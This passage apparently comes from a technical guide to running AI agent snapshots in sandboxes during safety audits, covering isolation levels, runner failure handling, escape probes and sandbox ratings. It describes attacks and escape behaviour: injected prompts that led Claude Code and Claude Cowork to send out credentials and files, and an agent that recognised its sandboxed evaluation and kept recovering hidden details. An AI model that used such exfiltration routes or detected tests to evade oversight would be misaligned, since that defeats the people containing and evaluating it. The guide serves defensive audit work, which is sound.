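| Internet | Only this run | Container behind an allowlist proxy | Repeatable conditions, and certainty that the agent didn't look up the answer |
| Internet | Keys, tests or verdicts | Separate computer behind an allowlist proxy | Repeatable conditions, certainty about looked-up answers, and the cost of a second machine |

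A snapshot with several needs gets the strictest level that applies, and the audit gives up everything listed for each need.

METR's *Isolation Levels* documents a simpler choice between two levels on Hawk, a platform that runs Inspect evaluations. At `standard`, a sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task's settings determine its network access. At `strict`, containers run without privileges on gVisor or in a microVM, and they can reach only what the evaluator allows. METR reports that most tasks run at `strict` unchanged. Those that fail often need something unusual, such as 32-bit programs or a browser that builds its own sandbox.

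GPUs are an exception on Hawk too. None of its stronger runtimes can pass a GPU through, so `strict` refuses GPU tasks unless the evaluator explicitly allows them. If allowed, the part of the task that uses the GPU runs as an ordinary container on the machine's own kernel. If that part also runs untrusted code, METR suggests compensating with no internet access, closer monitoring, human approval of actions or a dedicated machine.

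A microVM also hides the snapshot's activity from the host. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes companies asking why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine that runs Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. An auditor who wants a record of every program the snapshot starts has to collect it inside the virtual machine, which takes time. On Hawk's most restricted microVM setting, each program waits until the system has recorded its start. With half a processor core, a loop started about 35 programs per second, one after another, compared with 410 on a setting without the wait. At those rates, a software build that starts 10,000 programs in sequence would spend nearly five minutes starting them instead of 24 seconds.

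### Three cases

Suppose an auditor wants to check the DGM's claimed score of 50.0% on 200 SWE-bench tasks. The agent needs a shell, and the runner's host holds keys and hidden tests, so the auditor follows the table and chooses a microVM with the network off. To stay close to the original conditions, the auditor runs the loop's own container image inside the microVM with the same memory and time limits. If a task involves building container images, the microVM needs its own Docker service.

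This audit doesn't allow downloads, so the auditor installs the packages beforehand. It also can't confirm the score precisely. A score near 50% on 200 tasks has a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of up to 3.5 × √2 ≈ 5 points. A rerun at 44% therefore wouldn't contradict the claim, but one at 35% would need an explanation. A paired run in the loop's own environment would show whether isolation was responsible.

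To compare safety behaviour across successive versions of an agent, an auditor needs to run them all in the same environment. If version 14 added a tool that needs the internet, and only versions from 14 onward get a connection, the auditor can't tell whether the code or the connection changed their behaviour. The simplest solution is to run every version in a microVM with the network off and with imitation services and dummy credentials inside.

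The auditor shouldn't rely on the model to refuse harmful requests during these tests. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have stopped it. If the credentials are fake and the network is off, the auditor can record the same behaviour without leaking anything.

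Sandboxing makes the audit less realistic, so the agent may recognise that it is being tested. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the agent OpenClaw identified the institute by name and worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. Removing more detail from the environment may not help, because an unusually empty environment is also a clue. Comparing versions of an agent is still useful if they all recognise the test equally often, but a later version might have become better at recognising it.

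To screen 400 snapshots quickly, the auditor sorts them by what the static review found they need. ADAS functions that only call a model run in WASI inside a container, and each agent with a shell gets its own microVM. The few snapshots that need a GPU or the internet are set aside for a slower audit. Running five tasks per snapshot makes 2,000 runs. If each run spends 20 seconds on model calls, the calls take about 11 hours in sequence, or about 33 minutes spread across 20 machines.

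The screen is less sensitive than the longer test. If a fault appears in 10% of tasks, five independent tasks will reveal it with probability 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%, and 20 tasks with probability 88%. The verdict should therefore read "no fault found in five tasks" rather than "safe". Running the longer test on a random sample of the snapshots that pass would show roughly how much the screen misses.

Time pressure is a poor reason to weaken isolation when a snapshot won't start. On Hawk, an individual task's setting can raise the isolation level of its batch but not lower it. An audit runner could follow the same rule.

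### One audit run in order

A runner fails closed if an error leaves the snapshot stopped and unapproved. The runner should record the verdict as "incomplete" before doing anything else, and change it only after scoring succeeds.

| Step | What the runner does | What it does on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Rebuilds the files as text, hashes them and lists the snapshot's needs | Records "not rebuilt" and sends the files to a person |
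| Build | Creates an image in a disposable virtual machine with no keys | Saves the build log, deletes the machine and skips the snapshot |
| Start | Starts a fresh environment at the chosen level and checks its settings | Tries once more at the same level, then records an environment failure |
| Run | Gives the snapshot its task and times it from outside | Kills the environment and records the error or limit |
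| Export | Copies out one small result file | Stores the raw output and records "no valid result" |
| Score | Tests the result in a second fresh environment | Records "unscored", not a wrong answer |
| Destroy | Deletes the environment and its disk, and ends its access to the broker | Disconnects the machine and starts nothing else on it |

The runner must never respond to a failure by executing the snapshot on the host. Some tools have a similar fallback for convenience. The *Sandbox Isolation* page of one small agent project describes an `auto` mode that uses Bubblewrap, a Linux process sandbox, if it is available and otherwise falls back "when safe". A separate setting makes isolation compulsory, and an auditor should always turn on such a setting.

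Inspect's `local` option runs commands directly on the machine where the evaluation runs. METR's Hawk platform rejects this option at every isolation level and disables the code behind it, so neither a late change to the sandbox nor a resumed evaluation can re-enable it. If the platform can't provide the microVM that the evaluator requested, it refuses the run instead of starting a weaker sandbox.

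Rejecting `local` doesn't protect a runner whose adapter imports a snapshot, so the safest runner has no function that can execute snapshot code locally. People debugging a failed run should use the sandbox too.

Checking the settings at the start also catches mistakes that don't produce an error. If an evaluator forgets to allow a website, Hawk starts normally, and connections to that site fail during the run. Before handing over the task, the runner should compare the destinations the environment can reach with the planned list.

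The runner exports a single file because anything in a shared folder can outlast the sandbox. Docker explains that its sandbox command mounts the current folder by default and lets the agent change anything in it, including Git hooks, programs that Git runs automatically.

Even opening a folder can be risky. Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a project's settings take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, starting Claude Code in the folder ran a command that an attacker had put there. Anthropic fixed these flaws, but an auditor should still inspect exported files in a plain text viewer.

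The runner should destroy the environment from outside, without waiting for the snapshot to shut itself down. Hawk gives a sandbox at most 30 seconds to shut down, because a longer period could let it occupy the machine and delay the cleanup. Straiker, a company that offers a sandbox for high-risk agents, recommends keeping every control needed to contain or destroy an environment out of the agent's reach. Straiker runs only one environment at a time on each machine.

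### Testing the boundary with a probe snapshot

A probe snapshot is a harmless program that tries to do what the boundary should prevent. The auditor stores it in the same format as the real snapshots, so that the runner launches it in exactly the same way. It makes four kinds of attempt:

- **Reading:** The auditor puts a file containing a random phrase on the host, outside every shared folder. The probe tries to open it, and the auditor searches the exported output and the broker's log for the phrase.
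- **Writing:** The probe tries to create a file with a distinctive name outside its own folder. The auditor then looks for that file on the host.
- **Network access:** The probe tries to contact a server that the auditor controls, both by name and by numerical address. The server's log shows whether anything arrived.
- **Limits:** The probe tries to use slightly more memory, disk space, processes and time than the runner allows. The auditor sets these limits low for the test, so that little goes wrong if one of them doesn't work.

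The auditor should first run the probe in a disposable environment that allows all four. If the probe can't read the planted file even there, it has a bug, and its failure to read the file in the real sandbox wouldn't show that the sandbox had blocked it.

The probe's own report is not enough, because it can be wrong about what happens outside the sandbox. E2B, which sells cloud sandboxes, warns that its firewall has to accept a connection before it can determine whether to block it, so a program may see a successful connection although no data reaches the destination. METR notes that some sensitive-looking system files appear writable inside gVisor, but these are imitations, and writing to them doesn't affect the host. In both cases, a naive probe would wrongly report that isolation had failed.

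A report produced inside the sandbox can also be falsely reassuring. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe*, a free tool from a security consultancy, lists the files, processes and other resources that a program can reach from inside a sandbox. ControlPlane tells users to have their coding agent run the tool, but says it doesn't yet protect against an agent that rewrites the report. An auditor can use the tool to find exposed resources, but should base the pass or fail decision on evidence collected outside the sandbox.

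If the snapshot may contact some services, the probe should test those too. Claude Cowork was allowed to contact Anthropic's own API, and an outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this access to steal files. Hidden instructions in a document, along with the attacker's API key, led Claude to upload files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because Anthropic's API was on its allowlist. A probe can check for this weakness by trying to send its random phrase to each allowed service using a second account owned by the auditor.

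The auditor should repeat the tests on every type of machine and after any change to the launch settings, kernel or container software. METR warns that network guarantees differ between sandbox providers and advises checking each one before relying on it. A failed test should also stop the audit automatically. The *Verification checks* page of a personal project describes a command that runs 18 fixed checks and makes ten attempts to break out only if they all pass. Any failure makes the command return an error, which a runner could use to block the whole batch.

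### SandboxEval

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) is a larger set of tests for Linux environments that run code written by language models. It has 51 tests, handwritten in Python. Nineteen look for information about the system, its folders and its files, 17 check whether code can change files or permissions, eight try to communicate with the outside, and seven cover dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting the machine down.

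Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems, runs untrusted code under gVisor as an ordinary user, limits its resources, and blocks almost all network traffic. In tests, it stopped all eight attempts at outside communication and all seven dangerous operations. On a research laptop without a sandbox, the communication attempts succeeded, and so did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

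Testing found a possible problem even in Dyff, a carefully designed sandbox. Dyff exposed environment variables to the code, including keys and network addresses, and Rabin and colleagues then reviewed whether the container needed them.

Many of the other results needed interpretation. For example, the tests found 5,901 writable files, but the only writable folders were `/tmp`, which holds temporary files, and `/proc`, which mainly holds information about the user's own processes. Code in a container can normally access both. An auditor should decide in advance which results are acceptable, because a long list of harmless findings could hide a serious one.

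For safety, the team often tested whether an action seemed possible without carrying it out. They checked file permissions instead of changing important files, and inferred from the blocked network that a flood of web requests would fail. They acknowledge that the real outcome could differ. They also counted a test as "denied" if it didn't return the expected result, so a test that failed for an unrelated reason could be mistaken for one the sandbox had blocked. The laptop run helps with this by showing that the communication tests could succeed.

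The study covers one platform and one programming language. An auditor could reuse the tests as a checklist, but would have to add others for the broker, the export step and the scorer.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the auditor launches the probe 300 times and the boundary holds every time. If each launch fails independently with probability p, the chance of 300 successes is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

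p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The failure rate could therefore still be about 1%. A handy approximation for n trials without a failure is 3/n.

The calculation requires 300 trials that could have turned out differently. If the auditor repeats a fixed probe on one machine with fixed settings, whatever blocked it the first time will probably block it again, so 300 runs provide little more evidence than one. Launches spread over all the audit's machines and several days are more informative because they can reveal how often a machine starts with a wrong setting. Even a 1% rate would mean about 240 faulty launches in an audit of 24,000 runs, so the runner should check the settings at every start.

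The bound also applies only to the actions the probe tried. A real snapshot can read an error message, change its approach and try again. UK AISI's researchers strengthened their sandbox after each round of the OpenClaw experiment, but the agent kept finding new ways to recover the same information. A fixed probe written after the first round would have missed these methods.

In Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take control of a model, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. A low failure rate per attempt is therefore weak protection against an agent that can keep trying for hours. The increase doesn't prove that adapting made the attacks better, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% would succeed at least once 9.5% of the time. These figures also measure a model's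 resistance to instructions, not the strength of a sandbox.

An auditor can supplement the fixed probe by asking a person or a capable agent to attack an empty copy of the setup. Anthropic's experience suggests concentrating on the broker, the adapters and the code that exports results. These correspond to the proxy Anthropic built itself, which failed, while its virtual machines, seccomp filters and gVisor proved dependable. The auditor can also leave the planted file and server in place during real runs, so that any access to them stops the audit.

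### Published ratings of sandboxes

Ratings can help an auditor choose a product to test. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a public project from March 2026, scored 26 products on seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. The strength score runs from 0, for no protection, to 4, for a resource that doesn't exist inside the sandbox. E2B, which uses Firecracker, gets 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets in environment variables. Adding a broker can fix that weakness without changing products.

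The scores are less useful for choosing between a container and gVisor. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the project's scoring guide, gives 3 for isolation to both a user-space kernel, such as gVisor, and a container with a seccomp filter, although a snapshot in the container makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel. The project also rates a combination of products by taking the higher score on each layer. This assumes that the products work together and that neither weakens the other, which an auditor would have to test.

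The project marks its scores as awaiting community review and invites people who work on sandbox products to submit or change them, so a score may come from someone with an interest in it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of Coder, reports that nearly all the scores were inferred from documentation rather than hands-on testing. Coder sells development environments and has its own interest in how buyers judge sandboxes. The article praises the taxonomy but points out that it doesn't rate what happens after a sandbox fails or how quickly a warning reaches a person.

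Other schemes are narrower. *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)*, from LatticeFlow, a company that sells AI evaluations, gives one of two scores depending on whether the settings restrict outgoing traffic to an allowlist. It doesn't test whether the restriction works, and a list of one site gets the same score as a list of a hundred. The consultancy VirtusLab rates an organisation's practices instead of a product. Its criteria include auditing extensions that run outside the sandbox with the agent's privileges. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) sorts research on attacks and defences by which of five boundaries fails first, and doesn't rate products either.

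METR's `strict` label differs from all of these because Hawk enforces it. If a run starts at `strict`, every control in that level is in place. An audit runner can make its own labels equally informative by storing each verdict with the isolation level, a hash of the launch settings and the date of the last successful probe run.
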